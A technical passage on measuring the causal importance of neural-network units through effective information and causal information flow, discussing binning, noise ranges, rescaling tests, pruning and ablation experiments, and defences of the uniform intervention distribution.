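| 0.001 | 5.98 | 7.64 |

Half of the values imposed on the first unit produce an output of 0, and narrower bins cannot separate them. Halving the bin width therefore adds only about half a bit to its score. The second unit's effects are small but all different, so most of them can be distinguished only with narrow bins. If the bins are wide enough, all the outputs fall into one bin and the score is 0. Geiger describes the same effect in observational estimates when the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters of activations.

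The bins also need positions. For a tanh neuron, equal bins from −1 to 1 are an obvious choice, but ReLU activations have no upper limit. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) notes that there are many ways to bin them, and that the choice can change information estimates significantly. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* describes a ReLU network whose last ReLU layer has by far the largest activations. A single set of equal bins covering that layer's range would be too coarse for the other layers. The paper instead places the bins according to the observed activations, so they adjust to each layer's scale.

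*Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) sorted each neuron's activations into two bins. In earlier work, the researchers had split the activations at the neuron's median, which puts half of the values in each bin and gives the binned neuron the maximum entropy of 1 bit. They later judged this split inappropriate for most neurons and switched to a clustering algorithm that looks for two natural groups of values.

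Median boundaries also affect interventions. Suppose an experimenter divides a unit's activations into eight bins that each contain an eighth of the data, and imposes each bin equally often, drawing the exact value from the data in that bin. The result looks like effective information because the distribution over bins is uniform, but the imposed values follow the unit's natural distribution, which is the one that causal information flow uses.

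### Added noise and the dimmer switch

Chvykov and Hoel's dimmer-switch example uses noise instead of bins. The switch has settings θ from 0 to 1, and the bulb's brightness is f(θ), also from 0 to 1. Someone who aims for a particular setting misses it by a normally distributed error with standard deviation δ, the intervention error. Whoever measures the brightness makes another such error with standard deviation ε, the effect error. If the intended settings are uniform and both errors are small, then

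EI ≈ −½ ∫₀¹ log₂ [ 2πe ( (ε/f′(θ))² + δ² ) ] dθ

where f′(θ) is the slope of the brightness curve at θ.

The term ε/f′(θ) converts the effect error into an error in the setting. A given error in measuring brightness corresponds to a larger error in the switch's position where the brightness curve is flatter. The formula adds the squares of the two errors to get the total variance. For a normal distribution with variance σ², the continuous version of entropy is ½ log₂(2πeσ²), so the integral is the average uncertainty about the intended setting that remains after seeing the bulb. For a linear switch with both errors at 0.03, the formula gives about 2.5 bits, roughly enough to distinguish six settings.

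Chvykov and Hoel show that the linear switch has the highest EI of any smoothly rising switch with the same end points. All these switches have an average slope of 1, and a stretch flatter than average loses more information than a stretch steeper by the same amount gains. This result holds only if the effect error is the same at every brightness. If the error is proportional to brightness, as it roughly is for human eyes, the best curve is close to an exponential. A continuous switch transmits more information than an ordinary on-off switch when the intervention and effect errors are both small, but less when they are large, because the two settings of the on-off switch remain easy to tell apart.

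In a deterministic neural network, the experimenter can set an activation and read its effect exactly, so the intervention error δ and the effect error ε are both values that someone has to assume. If ε is 0 and δ is not, the slope disappears from the formula, and every unit with a smoothly rising effect gets the same score. A ranking therefore needs a nonzero ε. If δ is 0 and ε is not, the score is finite as long as the slope is never 0 over a whole interval of the range, and each tenfold reduction in ε adds 3.3 bits.

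The formula requires errors that are small compared with the range, and a slope that changes little over the distance an error covers. ReLU units violate the second condition wherever they are off, because their slope there is 0, which makes the formula give minus infinity. The actual information is still finite and positive, so one has to calculate it directly.

One way to choose ε from data is to use a network's prediction error. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) treats a trained network's output as the mean of a normal distribution and sets the spread from the network's average error on its training data. Differences in output smaller than this error then contribute little to the measure. This makes sense when the effect variable is the network's prediction, but a hidden unit usually has no correct value to measure an error against.

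### Maximum entropy needs a range

The real line, unlike a finite set of states, has no maximum-entropy distribution, because a uniform distribution over an interval of width L has entropy log₂ L, which grows without limit as the interval widens.

In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) tried to adapt a measure of integrated information, based on maximum-entropy interventions, to continuous recordings of brain activity. They point out that the measure does not apply to continuous variables unless the set of possible values is closed and bounded. To compare it with their own measure, they replaced the maximum-entropy distribution with independent normal distributions, giving each element the mean and variance it has in the running system.

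Which distribution has the highest entropy depends on the constraints imposed. It is a normal distribution if the mean and variance are fixed, but an exponential distribution if only the mean is fixed and the variable is never negative, as with a ReLU activation. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) concludes that no principle determines which constraints to impose on a continuous variable.

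Barrett and Seth's own measure uses the distribution the system actually produces. They acknowledge that it doesn't work for deterministic systems, because it includes no intervention to introduce probabilities. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2019), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, call the actual distribution the pragmatic choice for continuous data, but say that using it measures a system's dynamics rather than its mechanism. Their replacement for the maximum-entropy distribution keeps the interventions, so it could be applied to a deterministic network, but its width comes from the running system.

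Even for a bounded unit, what counts as a uniform distribution over its states depends on the scale used to describe them. One can describe a tanh neuron's state by its output or by the weighted sum that tanh takes as input. If the experimenter draws outputs uniformly between −0.99 and 0.99, 77% of them lie between −0.76 and 0.76. If the experimenter instead draws weighted sums uniformly over the corresponding range, only 38% of the outputs lie between −0.76 and 0.76.

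Chvykov and Hoel avoid some of this difficulty by defining effective information relative to a set of possible interventions, which they treat as part of the causal model. A user can move a dimmer switch anywhere between its two ends, which gives both the range and a reasonable scale. But an experimenter can overwrite a network's activation with any number the computer can store, so the set of interventions that are possible in practice gives no useful range.

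For a general interval of width L, the formula for the dimmer switch becomes

EI ≈ log₂ L − average of ½ log₂ [ 2πe ( (ε/f′(x))² + δ² ) ]

with the average taken over the interval. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives a version for many dimensions without intervention error, and warns that L always dominates the result. With n inputs, the first term becomes n log₂ L, so at L = 1,000 each input adds about 10 bits before the network's function has entered the calculation. Researchers using this version to compare detailed and simplified descriptions of a system found that EI kept increasing with the number of dimensions. They dealt with this by dividing EI by the number of dimensions, which makes log₂ L cancel when one compares two systems over the same range.

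The division changes nothing for single units, since each has one dimension. The term log₂ L already cancels when both units receive the same noise, but the average slope can also depend on the interval, and that dependence does not cancel.

### Two units that swap places

Take two units with the effects tanh(3x) and 0.8x, and let ε = 0.001 and δ = 0. The first effect is steep in the middle and flattens out towards both ends, while the second has the same modest slope everywhere. With no intervention error, the formula reduces to

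EI ≈ log₂ L + average of log₂ f′(x) − log₂(ε√(2πe))

and the last term is the same for both units.

| Range of the uniform noise | tanh(3x) | 0.8x |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| −1 to 1 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

Doubling the range gives the linear unit exactly 1 more bit, because it doubles the number of distinguishable effects. The tanh unit gains the same bit from the wider interval but loses about 1.8 bits because its average log-slope falls. Its slope is 3 at the centre, 0.54 at x = 0.5 and 0.03 at x = 1, so many of the newly included values have almost the same effect. The two units score equally when the noise ranges from about −0.79 to 0.79.

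The small-error approximation is rough at the ends of the wider interval, where tanh is nearly flat, but the inaccuracy there is much too small to account for a lead of 0.8 bits. Better measurements, meaning a smaller ε, would not change either ranking, because they would raise all four scores by the same amount.

Rankings also change in units with a few discrete states, but the change is harder to notice here because both rows of the table use a uniform distribution, and a researcher could report either as "the" effective information. The narrower range is closer to what the network does if the units' real activations stay within 0.3 of zero, but if they often reach 1, it leaves out the region where the tanh unit stops responding.

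### A rescaling test

ReLU networks can be used to check whether a score measures the network's function or just the particular weights used to express it. For any positive number α, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by α therefore multiplies its activation by α on every input, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) describes the family of networks reachable by this rescaling, all of which compute the same function.

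A ReLU unit that feeds a later sum with a weight of 0.8 scores 7.6 bits under uniform noise from 0 to 1, with ε = 0.001 and δ = 0. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights and bias by 4 and dividing its outgoing weights by 4 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. But the outgoing weight is now 0.2, so if the noise still runs from 0 to 1, the score falls to 5.6 bits.

This happens because imposing values from 0 to 1 on the new unit has the same effects as imposing values from 0 to ¼ on the old one. If the noise range scales with the unit and runs from 0 to 4, the score returns to 7.6 bits.

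Rescaling can also raise a score. If the unit's later effect were tanh(3x), a factor of 2 would raise its fixed-range score from 6.8 to 7.6 bits, because the noise would no longer reach the flattest part of the curve. Since each unit can have its own α, rescaling could reorder a ranking based on a fixed noise range without changing what the network computes.

Some other measures change under this rescaling. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), this undermined attempts to describe a trained network by the broadness of its basin in weight space. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), on simplifying networks by replacing units, makes the same point about ranking units by the variance of their activations. Rescaling a unit by α multiplies its variance by α², so independent rescalings can put units with nonzero variance in any order. The paper's own score multiplies the variance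 by the squared length of the unit's outgoing weights, which rescaling divides by α², so the score stays the same.

Causal information flow passes the test without adjustment when the effect variable is the network's output, because a unit's natural distribution scales with its activations. Effective information passes if the experimenter sets each unit's range from that unit's own activations, for example from 0 to its largest activation on the dataset.

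Any intervention error has to stretch too. In the example above, with δ also at 0.001, the unit scores 7.24 bits before the change. If only the range grows, it scores 7.57 bits afterwards, since the same δ is now a smaller fraction of the range. With δ = 0.004, it is back to 7.24. Chvykov and Hoel's formula makes this easier to see when rearranged as

EI ≈ log₂ [ L / (δ√(2πe)) ] − average of ½ log₂ [ 1 + (ε/(δf′(x)))² ]

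Multiplying the activations by 4 multiplies L and δ by 4 and divides the slope by 4, so L/δ, δf′ and the score stay the same. Chvykov and Hoel prove a many-dimensional version of this, in which the score stays the same when the system is described in different coordinates, as long as the interventions and their errors are converted to the new coordinates too.

The effect error ε needs similar care if the effect variable is a hidden ReLU unit. If ε stays fixed, multiplying that unit's activation by 4 adds 2 bits to the score of any unit feeding it, because differences in the activation become four times larger. Using the network's output as the effect variable avoids this problem, since the rescaling does not change the output.

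A fixed range fails the rescaling test, but many other choices pass it. Suppose two ReLU units, J and K, have the same outgoing weight into a later sum. J's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 3, while K's have a standard deviation of 0.5 and, because of a few unusual inputs, a maximum of 10. With uniform noise from 0 to each unit's maximum, K scores 1.7 bits higher than J. With Barrett and Seth's normal distributions, J scores 1 bit higher than K. Both methods pass the rescaling test, but the first allows a single extreme input to determine the range, and the second includes negative values, which a ReLU unit never produces.

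The scale of a feature direction is a convention in any kind of network. Halving the length of the vector that defines the direction changes the number assigned to each activation pattern, but not the patterns themselves. The experimenter therefore has to measure noise along the direction relative to how much the activations normally vary, or fix the length of every vector by a rule.

### The "most informative" weight

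Mattsson and colleagues calculated the EI of a single connection between two neurons, with no bias, while varying its weight. EI is low at very small weights because the second neuron hardly responds to the first. It is also low at very large weights for a sigmoid neuron (one whose output rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve), because the output is usually close to 0 or 1. They found that EI peaks in between, at a weight of e ≈ 2.718 for sigmoid neurons, coth(1) ≈ 1.313 for tanh neurons and 1 for ReLU neurons. They suggest that the most important weights in a network may be the most informative ones rather than the largest.

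These values come from simulations, without a derivation, and the small-error formula shows what they depend on. Let s be the sigmoid curve, w the weight, and R the upper end of uniform noise that starts at zero. With δ = 0, the score is

EI ≈ log₂(wR) + average of log₂ s′(u) for u from 0 to wR − log₂(ε√(2πe))

The weight w and the range R appear only as the product wR, and the peak is at wR ≈ 2.85, so the best weight depends on the range. It is about 5.7 for noise from 0 to 0.5, 2.85 for noise from 0 to 1, and 1.43 for noise from 0 to 2.

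Sigmoid activations lie between 0 and 1, so noise from 0 to 1 is the natural choice here, and the formula's peak for that range, 2.85, is only a little above the reported value. The curve is so flat near its peak that the formula's scores at weights of 2.85 and e differ by about 0.002 bits, which a simulation could easily miss. For tanh with noise from −1 to 1, the formula puts the peak at 1.42, again a little above the reported 1.313. Coarse bins might shift the peaks slightly, since the formula assumes fine resolution, but e and coth(1) have no special role in the formula.

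Saturation, which Mattsson and colleagues give as the reason for the decline at high weights, doesn't explain the ReLU peak, because a ReLU neuron has no upper limit. With noise from 0 to 1 and a fixed effect error, its score rises by 1 bit each time the weight doubles. A peak at a weight of exactly 1 would be expected if the bins covered outputs only up to 1, so that every larger output fell into the last bin.

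The broader observation holds for sigmoid and tanh neurons. Over any fixed range of noise, strengthening a connection beyond a certain weight reduces the information it transmits. That weight also depends on the bias. For noise between 0 and 1, a bias of −w/2 centres the weighted sum on the steepest part of the sigmoid and doubles the most informative weight to 5.7.

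## What experiments on networks have shown

Experiments can test these scores by tracking how they change as a network learns, or by checking whether removing high-scoring units affects the network more than removing others. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tried both with effective information (EI), and others used causal information flow to explain image classifiers. These studies used networks that are tiny by today's standards, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 intervene on neurons in language models, but measure the effects in other ways.

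### Whole layers during training

Mattsson and colleagues trained two small classifiers three times each, starting from different random weights, and measured the EI between neighbouring layers throughout training. One classifier sorts iris flowers into three species and has layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 neurons. The other classifies shrunken images of digits and has layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 neurons.

EI changed most while the loss, the error that training reduces, was falling fastest. It was roughly flat once the networks began to overfit, improving on the training examples but not on new ones. Versions of the digit network with tanh and ReLU neurons behaved broadly the same way. Mattsson and colleagues describe the match between EI and the loss as qualitative.

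This match between changes in EI and changes in the loss is weak evidence that EI captures something specific about learning. The networks were trained with plain gradient descent, where a step with a small learning rate η moves the weights by η‖g‖ and lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. The loss therefore falls fastest when the weights are moving fastest, and almost any quantity computed from the weights would tend to change most at the same time. A fairer test would check whether EI follows the loss more closely than, say, the average size of the weights does.

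Mattsson and colleagues also added redundant hidden layers to the digit network. Accuracy stayed the same, and the sensitivity and degeneracy of the added layers barely changed during training. They take this to mean that the layers contributed nothing. It could also mean that training hardly changed those layers' weights, in which case any score would have stayed about the same.

None of these experiments tests scores for single units. Mattsson and colleagues did not remove any neurons, and a layer's effective information (EI) could stay constant while two of its neurons swapped roles.

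### What the estimates cost

The layers had to be small because covering the joint states of a larger layer takes too many samples. With 8 bins per neuron, ten million samples visit each joint state of a six-neuron layer about 38 times on average. With seven neurons the average is about 5, and with eight it is less than 1. A state sampled only once seems to have a certain effect, so the estimate misses the apparent noise that binning creates. This is probably why Mattsson and colleagues' estimates of EI first rose with the number of samples and then fell.

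For the digit network's 25 inputs, ten million samples would almost certainly never repeat a joint state, so the estimate would equal the entropy of the next layer's binned states. The estimate is still meaningful, because in a deterministic network this entropy is exactly the EI without binning the inputs. The number of samples needed then depends on the width of the later layer, which here has only six neurons. Estimating EI from this entropy doesn't help if both layers are wide.

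Scores for pairs of neurons are easier to estimate, but their errors add up. Mutual information estimated from a histogram tends to be too high, by about

(B − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

for B bins per variable and N samples, if the samples reach every cell of the histogram. With 256 bins and a million samples, this is 0.05 bits per connection, or 42 bits over the 900 connections between two layers of 30 neurons. Mattsson and colleagues found that EI_parts, the sum of the pairwise scores, kept falling as they added samples, and with 256 bins could take millions to settle. For larger layers, such as those of the digit network, they measured it with up to two million samples, fitted a curve, and read off its value at 10¹⁵ samples.

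### Choosing neurons to remove

Pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting parts of it, tests unit scores more directly. If the scores are good, deleting the lowest-scoring neurons should do little damage. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (Ferianc, Sankaran and colleagues, 2021) adapts EI to prune trained networks without access to their training data.

Ferianc and colleagues drew noise from a standard normal distribution instead of a uniform one because they considered it closer to real data. They applied the noise only to the network's input and let it spread through the trained layers. To score a neuron, they estimated its mutual information with each neuron feeding into it, using 32 bins and 5,000 samples, and summed the estimates.

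This score differs from the EI of a unit. It measures how much information a neuron shares with its inputs and doesn't account for its effect on later layers, so a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero could still score highly. Because the experimenters set only the network's input, two hidden neurons can also share information through that common cause even if the weight between them is zero.

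The test covered 12 fully connected ReLU networks for each of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) and SVHN (house numbers). The networks had one to three hidden layers, with 64 to 256 neurons each for CIFAR-10 and 16 to 64 for SVHN. Ferianc and colleagues compared removing neurons by their scores with random removal, removal by weight size, and three other methods that need no data. Across the 12 networks, using their scores raised error less, especially when they removed only a small share of the neurons, but they call the improvements marginal. In the smallest networks, which they tested with three random seeds, the advantage appeared mainly on CIFAR-10.

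The method did worse than the alternatives on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing). Ferianc and colleagues attribute this to the images, which are mostly zeros and so look nothing like normally distributed noise. If they are right, a ranking's quality depends on how closely the intervention distribution q resembles the data. But they didn't rerun the scores with different noise, so the explanation is untested. The method also did worse in deeper networks, which they attribute to the assumption that a neuron's incoming connections are independent.

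The scores in the first hidden layer may also mostly reflect estimation error. For 32 bins and 5,000 samples, the formula above gives an upward bias of up to 0.14 bits per connection. The real bias is smaller because many histogram cells stay empty. But each image in these datasets has 3,072 input values, so if the weights are similar in size, one input shares only about 0.0002 bits with a neuron's weighted sum. The estimation error is larger for neurons whose activations spread over more bins, and neurons with large weights tend to have widely spread activations. This could explain why the scores in the first layer of the largest CIFAR-10 network had a correlation of 0.86 with a ranking by weight size.

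Ferianc and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the two rankings are completely different overall. They base this on Kendall's τ, which measures how often two rankings order a pair of neurons the same way. For the second layer of the same network, they report a τ of −0.15 but a Spearman rank correlation of 0.5. For two rankings of that length without ties, the Spearman correlation can be at most about 0.28 when τ is −0.15, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

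Removing a neuron means replacing its activation with some value, so removal tests also involve an arbitrary choice. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) compared replacing the activation with zero and replacing it with the neuron's average activation. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using the average sometimes did less damage in the first layer, while using zero usually did less in the second. None of the paper's information-based importance measures indicated good classification performance.

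In a more recent pruning experiment, Nair, Regmi and Rizk (2026), in *CausalGate*, removed whole modules of language models instead of single neurons. Their main experiment used TinyLlama, which has 44 such modules. They set each module's output to zero and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's altered and original next-word predictions. The rankings were unstable because these raw scores varied so much from one training step to the next, so Nair and colleagues trained a smoothed version instead.

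Using the smoothed scores to remove 10% of the modules raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 13.6 to 18.5. Using the size of the modules' activations instead raised it to 81.1. This favours intervention over observation, though the comparison is confounded because the smoothed scores were also trained directly to keep the model's predictions accurate. With 5% of the modules removed, a rival method called GateSkip had a perplexity of 14.7, compared with 16.0 for the smoothed scores.

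### Information flow from learned factors

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) used causal information flow to explain image classifiers without looking at their internal units. They trained a second network, a generator, to produce images from a short list of numbers called latent factors. Training rewarded the generator for producing realistic images and for giving some of the factors, α, a large information flow to the classifier's output Y. The remaining factors, β, only had to help make the images realistic.

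Nothing in this set-up causes the factors, so setting them is equivalent to observing them, and the flow from α to Y is their mutual information I(α;Y). Its value depends on the distribution of α, which serves as q here. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues fixed this prior in advance as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for each factor. If a classifier changes its answer whenever a certain factor exceeds 1, the flow is 0.63 bits under their prior, but doubling the standard deviation while keeping the same generator raises it to 0.89 bits.

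The prior is less arbitrary than this suggests. The generator has to turn samples from the prior into images that resemble the dataset, so if the prior were wider, a retrained generator would largely compensate by rescaling. In effect, the prior stands in for the natural distribution of whole images.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues first explained a classifier that distinguishes the handwritten digits 3 and 8, using one α factor and seven β factors. Changing the α factor turned one digit into the other, while changing the β factors altered features such as thickness and slant. For a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, they used two α factors and four β factors. Information flow was large from the α factors and small from the β factors, as training had encouraged. They then replaced one factor at a time with a random draw from the prior. Replacing an α factor made the classifier much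 less accurate, while replacing a β factor had almost no effect.

*Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation* (Tran, Akimoto and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing the choice of q. Its factors are on-off switches for parts of an image, such as the middle stroke of the letter E. A prior that treats the switches as independent gives weight to combinations of strokes that don't occur in any letter, so the paper compares this prior with a distribution estimated from the data, in which strokes that usually appear together stay correlated.

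They trained the system ten times with each distribution, then flipped switches on real images and counted how often the classifier's answer changed. With the independent prior, some runs had a high information flow although the switches seldom changed the answer. The two measures agreed better with the estimated distribution. So a poorly chosen q can produce high scores for factors that seldom affect the classifier's answer on real data. But the distribution was part of the training objective, so changing it also changed which factors the system learned. The experiment therefore can't show how changing q would affect the scores of a fixed set of units.

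### Replacing neurons in language models

Experiments on language models usually replace a neuron's activation with a single value and measure how much the answer changes. They don't compute EI or causal information flow. If the imposed value is always the same, nothing varies and I_q is 0, so these experiments compare the altered run with the normal one. The choice of replacement value affects the result much as the choice of q affects I_q. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) lists four options: zero, the neuron's average, its value on another input, and its most common value.

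Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a case where two of these options led to opposite conclusions. He asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-choice questions about capital cities. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and measured the margin, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for the wrong one.

Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the selected neurons matter by the usual standard. But giving them the values they take on other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, typically deviating by 0.12 from values of about 2.5, so zero was far outside their range.

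If the effect variable were the margin, I_q would give these neurons a substantial score under a distribution that includes zero. Under the natural distribution on these questions, their score would be close to 0 unless the resolution were fine enough to register changes of about 1%. If the effect variable were the model's final choice, even a 27% drop in the margin wouldn't register, because the right answer would still be ahead.

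Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) fix this choice in advance in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability. They take every replacement value from a run on another, specified input, so that each component only receives values it could really have. They point out that the choice of input largely defines the task. For example, a model might have to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name Mary. If the replacement values come from a sentence with a random name in place of one of the originals, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, which isn't quite the same as how it produces the name at all.

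Mueller and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the units. Sparse autoencoders, which learn feature directions from a model's activations without labels, were no better than ordinary neurons at locating the variables that a task depends on. A method that learns directions with supervision did best. So even once the replacement values are chosen, the results depend on the choice of units.

### Do different rankings agree?

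*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares an intervention-based ranking of neurons with an information-based one in five language models. Each model had to copy a website's domain name or IP address from a record in its prompt. The researchers identified the attention heads involved, which move information between positions in the text, and then treated each number in a head's output as a neuron.

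The intervention-based ranking scored each neuron by how much less likely the correct answer became when the neuron was set to zero. The other ranking sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins and scored the neuron by information gain, which is how many bits of information the bin gives about whether the prompt called for network information or was an ordinary question. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one of the five models. In three others, their top neurons belonged to the same head, although in one of those models only one head was left to choose from.

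The disagreement comes partly from the difference between intervening and observing, and partly from the rankings' different targets, since one concerns the probability of the model's answer and the other the type of prompt. The comparison also covers only the top neuron, with a single run per model, so the rest of the rankings may have been more alike or less.

Kadir and colleagues also tested how well the top neuron under the intervention-based ranking could detect that a model was retrieving network information. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On data like that used to select the neurons, the single-neuron detector scored at least 0.969 in four models and 0.665 in the fifth. On independent internet records, its score fell below 0.5 in three of the five models. Detectors that used the full output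 of the selected heads stayed at 0.971 or above. This tests what one can read from a neuron rather than what the neuron does, but the results are still a reason not to rely on a ranking from one dataset.

### Are the selected neurons unique?

A ranking usually ends in a short list of units. Yavuz's second experiment tries every subset of such a list to test whether the listed units are the mechanism behind a behaviour. He used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

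In three small models from different families, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions in the first two and 8 of 10 in the third. Replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 and found that the whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four, eight and seven neurons in the three models. On some other questions, a single neuron was enough.

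For 17 of the 28 questions on which the full group could change the answer, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. Listing one such subset as "the" responsible neurons would leave out another that has the same effect. If anything, these results understate the number of alternatives, because adding more candidate neurons could reveal new subsets but couldn't remove the existing ones. However, Yavuz identified these subsets from the margin and didn't check that each one changed the text the model wrote.

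Alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They appeared on 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs confirming on new questions. The neurons had much weaker effects on other questions. Replacing their values with those from the matching simpler question typically reduced the margin by 9% to 18% on other questions, but by more than 150% on their own question, enough to reverse the preference.

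Kadir and colleagues found something similar for attention heads. They searched for important heads with two methods, one that removed heads individually and one that built up a group step by step. In every model, the two methods selected sets that shared only three to five heads, yet removing either set did about the same damage.

### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have recomputed the scores of the same units in a trained network under several intervention distributions. Such a test would take hardly more computation than scoring the units once, because computing EI for single units on real inputs already involves recording the effect of every imposed value. For a layer of 1,000 units, with a grid of 32 values for each unit and 1,000 inputs, that takes 32 million partial runs. The recorded effects can then be reweighted for each new intervention distribution q without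 further runs.

The comparison would include a uniform distribution over the full grid, a uniform distribution over a narrower range, and each unit's natural distribution, with everything else unchanged. Channel capacity can be computed from the same records.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because two rankings will differ somewhat even if q stays the same. The experimenter could measure this difference by computing the scores on two separate halves of the inputs and comparing the rankings. Only disagreement beyond that level would count as an effect of q. Among 1,000 units, two unrelated top-100 lists would share 10 units on average. The experimenter should leave out units that score 0 on every input under every distribution, since they would make the rankings seem to agree more than they do.

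The final step would be to remove the top units from each ranking and measure the damage on ordinary data and on unusual inputs. The ranking based on the natural distribution should predict the damage better on ordinary data, while those based on capacity or a wide uniform distribution may do better on unusual inputs. Yavuz's results suggest repeating the removals with several replacement values, and removing units both singly and in groups to detect redundant ones.

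## The objection that the arbitrariness has only been moved

For a single input, a deterministic network leaves undefined what would probably have happened if a unit had taken another value. Setting the unit at random fills this gap, but someone then has to decide how often to impose each value. A sceptic can reply that the arbitrary step is still there and has only moved into the intervention distribution q. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

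1. The network's mechanism does not fix q.
2. Rankings of units change with q.
3. No choice of q is privileged over the others.
4. Therefore, a ranking reflects the researcher's choice as much as it reflects the network.

The sceptic disputes how to turn a list of effects into a single score, not the effects themselves. Anyone can set a unit to 3 and see what the network outputs, and the result doesn't depend on q.

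### Distributions that come with the network

One could deny the first premise by counting the data as part of the system, since a network and its data together determine every unit's natural distribution. But it isn't clear which data to count. A language model processes its training text, the examples developers use to fine-tune it, and its users' requests, and the same weights can give a different natural distribution for each. Hoel also objects in principle, because he thinks that causation, by definition, doesn't simply depend on how the data are distributed.

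Researchers can even define a distribution from the network alone, without any data. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and accept a limited number at a time, so the number of possible inputs is finite. Treating all of these inputs as equally likely gives each hidden unit a distribution of values. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, and few researchers would want a ranking based on how a model processes gibberish.

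The first premise is therefore slightly too strong. The network and its data provide several candidates for q, but the weights do not determine which one to use, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise.

### What stays the same when q changes

The second premise is true in the sense that reversals are possible, as in the example of units A and B. Nobody appears to have scored the same units under several distributions, so how often reversals happen in trained networks is unknown. The conclusion that the choice of distribution counts "as much as" the network depends on how often they do. The choice would make little difference if the top-100 lists under several reasonable distributions shared 95 units, and nearly all the difference if the lists overlapped hardly more than chance would predict.

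The network also fixes the score as a function of q, so choosing q only selects one value of that function. In a fixed context, the function determines which states share an effect. If q gives probability 1/2 to each of two states, the score is 1 bit if their effects differ and 0 if they are the same. For a unit with eight bins, testing all 28 pairs this way recovers the partition, and the partition gives the score under every other q.

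Ranking units requires one number per unit, and getting that number from the function requires choosing a particular q. A sceptic who accepts the argument so far can therefore still ask whether any q is better justified than the others.

### Defences of the uniform distribution

Supporters of effective information (EI) give several reasons for preferring the uniform distribution. One advantage listed by Comolatti and Hoel is that it is equivalent to randomisation, which cuts a variable's links to common causes. In a drug trial, for example, a coin flip can decide who receives the drug, so sicker patients are no more likely to get it than healthier ones.

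However, giving the drug to a random tenth of the patients would remove this link just as well. Randomisation removes confounding if the treatment is independent of the patient's condition, whatever proportion is treated. In a network, drawing a unit's value from a randomly chosen other run meets the same requirement while keeping the unit's natural distribution. The analogy with a trial therefore supports causal information flow as much as it supports EI.

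Equal groups make a trial more precise by reducing sampling error. With 1,000 patients and equally variable outcomes in both groups, the variance of the estimated effect is about 2.8 times as large when 100 patients receive the drug as when 500 do. A deterministic network in a fixed context has no sampling error to reduce, because it gives the same response every time.

A trial also differs from EI in that the expected difference between treated and untreated patients is the same whether the groups are equal or split nine to one. Interventional mutual information depends on the proportions. If a binary unit completely determines the output, the interventional mutual information is 1 bit when the unit's two values are weighted equally and 0.469 bits when they are weighted nine to one.

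Comolatti and Hoel add that uniform interventions are maximally informative because they inject the most entropy, but they don't always transmit the most information. For unit A, giving state 4 half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other three states injects less entropy than a uniform distribution (1.79 bits instead of 2) but transmits more information. If the goal is to transmit as much information as possible, the distribution to use is the one that achieves channel capacity.

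Another defence is that the uniform distribution doesn't depend on the data. Hoel gives the example of a cycle of units that each copy the one before. The mutual information between neighbours depends entirely on how much the initial state varies. If the cycle always starts in the same state, the mutual information is zero, even though each unit's state is both sufficient and necessary for the next.

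This is a good objection to using a natural distribution that leaves out some states. But the copying is detectable under any distribution that gives both states some probability, and sufficiency and necessity are both 1 under every such distribution. A fixed 70/30 split, like a uniform one, doesn't depend on the data. For continuous activations, even the uniform distribution's range usually comes from the data, because a fixed range fails the rescaling test.

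Hoel also describes the uniform distribution as treating all states equally as possible interventions. This resembles the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer one. In *Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason*, Janzing (2021) notes that the uniform distribution is the only one that stays the same under any relabeling of the alternatives. Any argument against it therefore implies that the alternatives aren't symmetric, which he thinks makes the principle somewhat circular.

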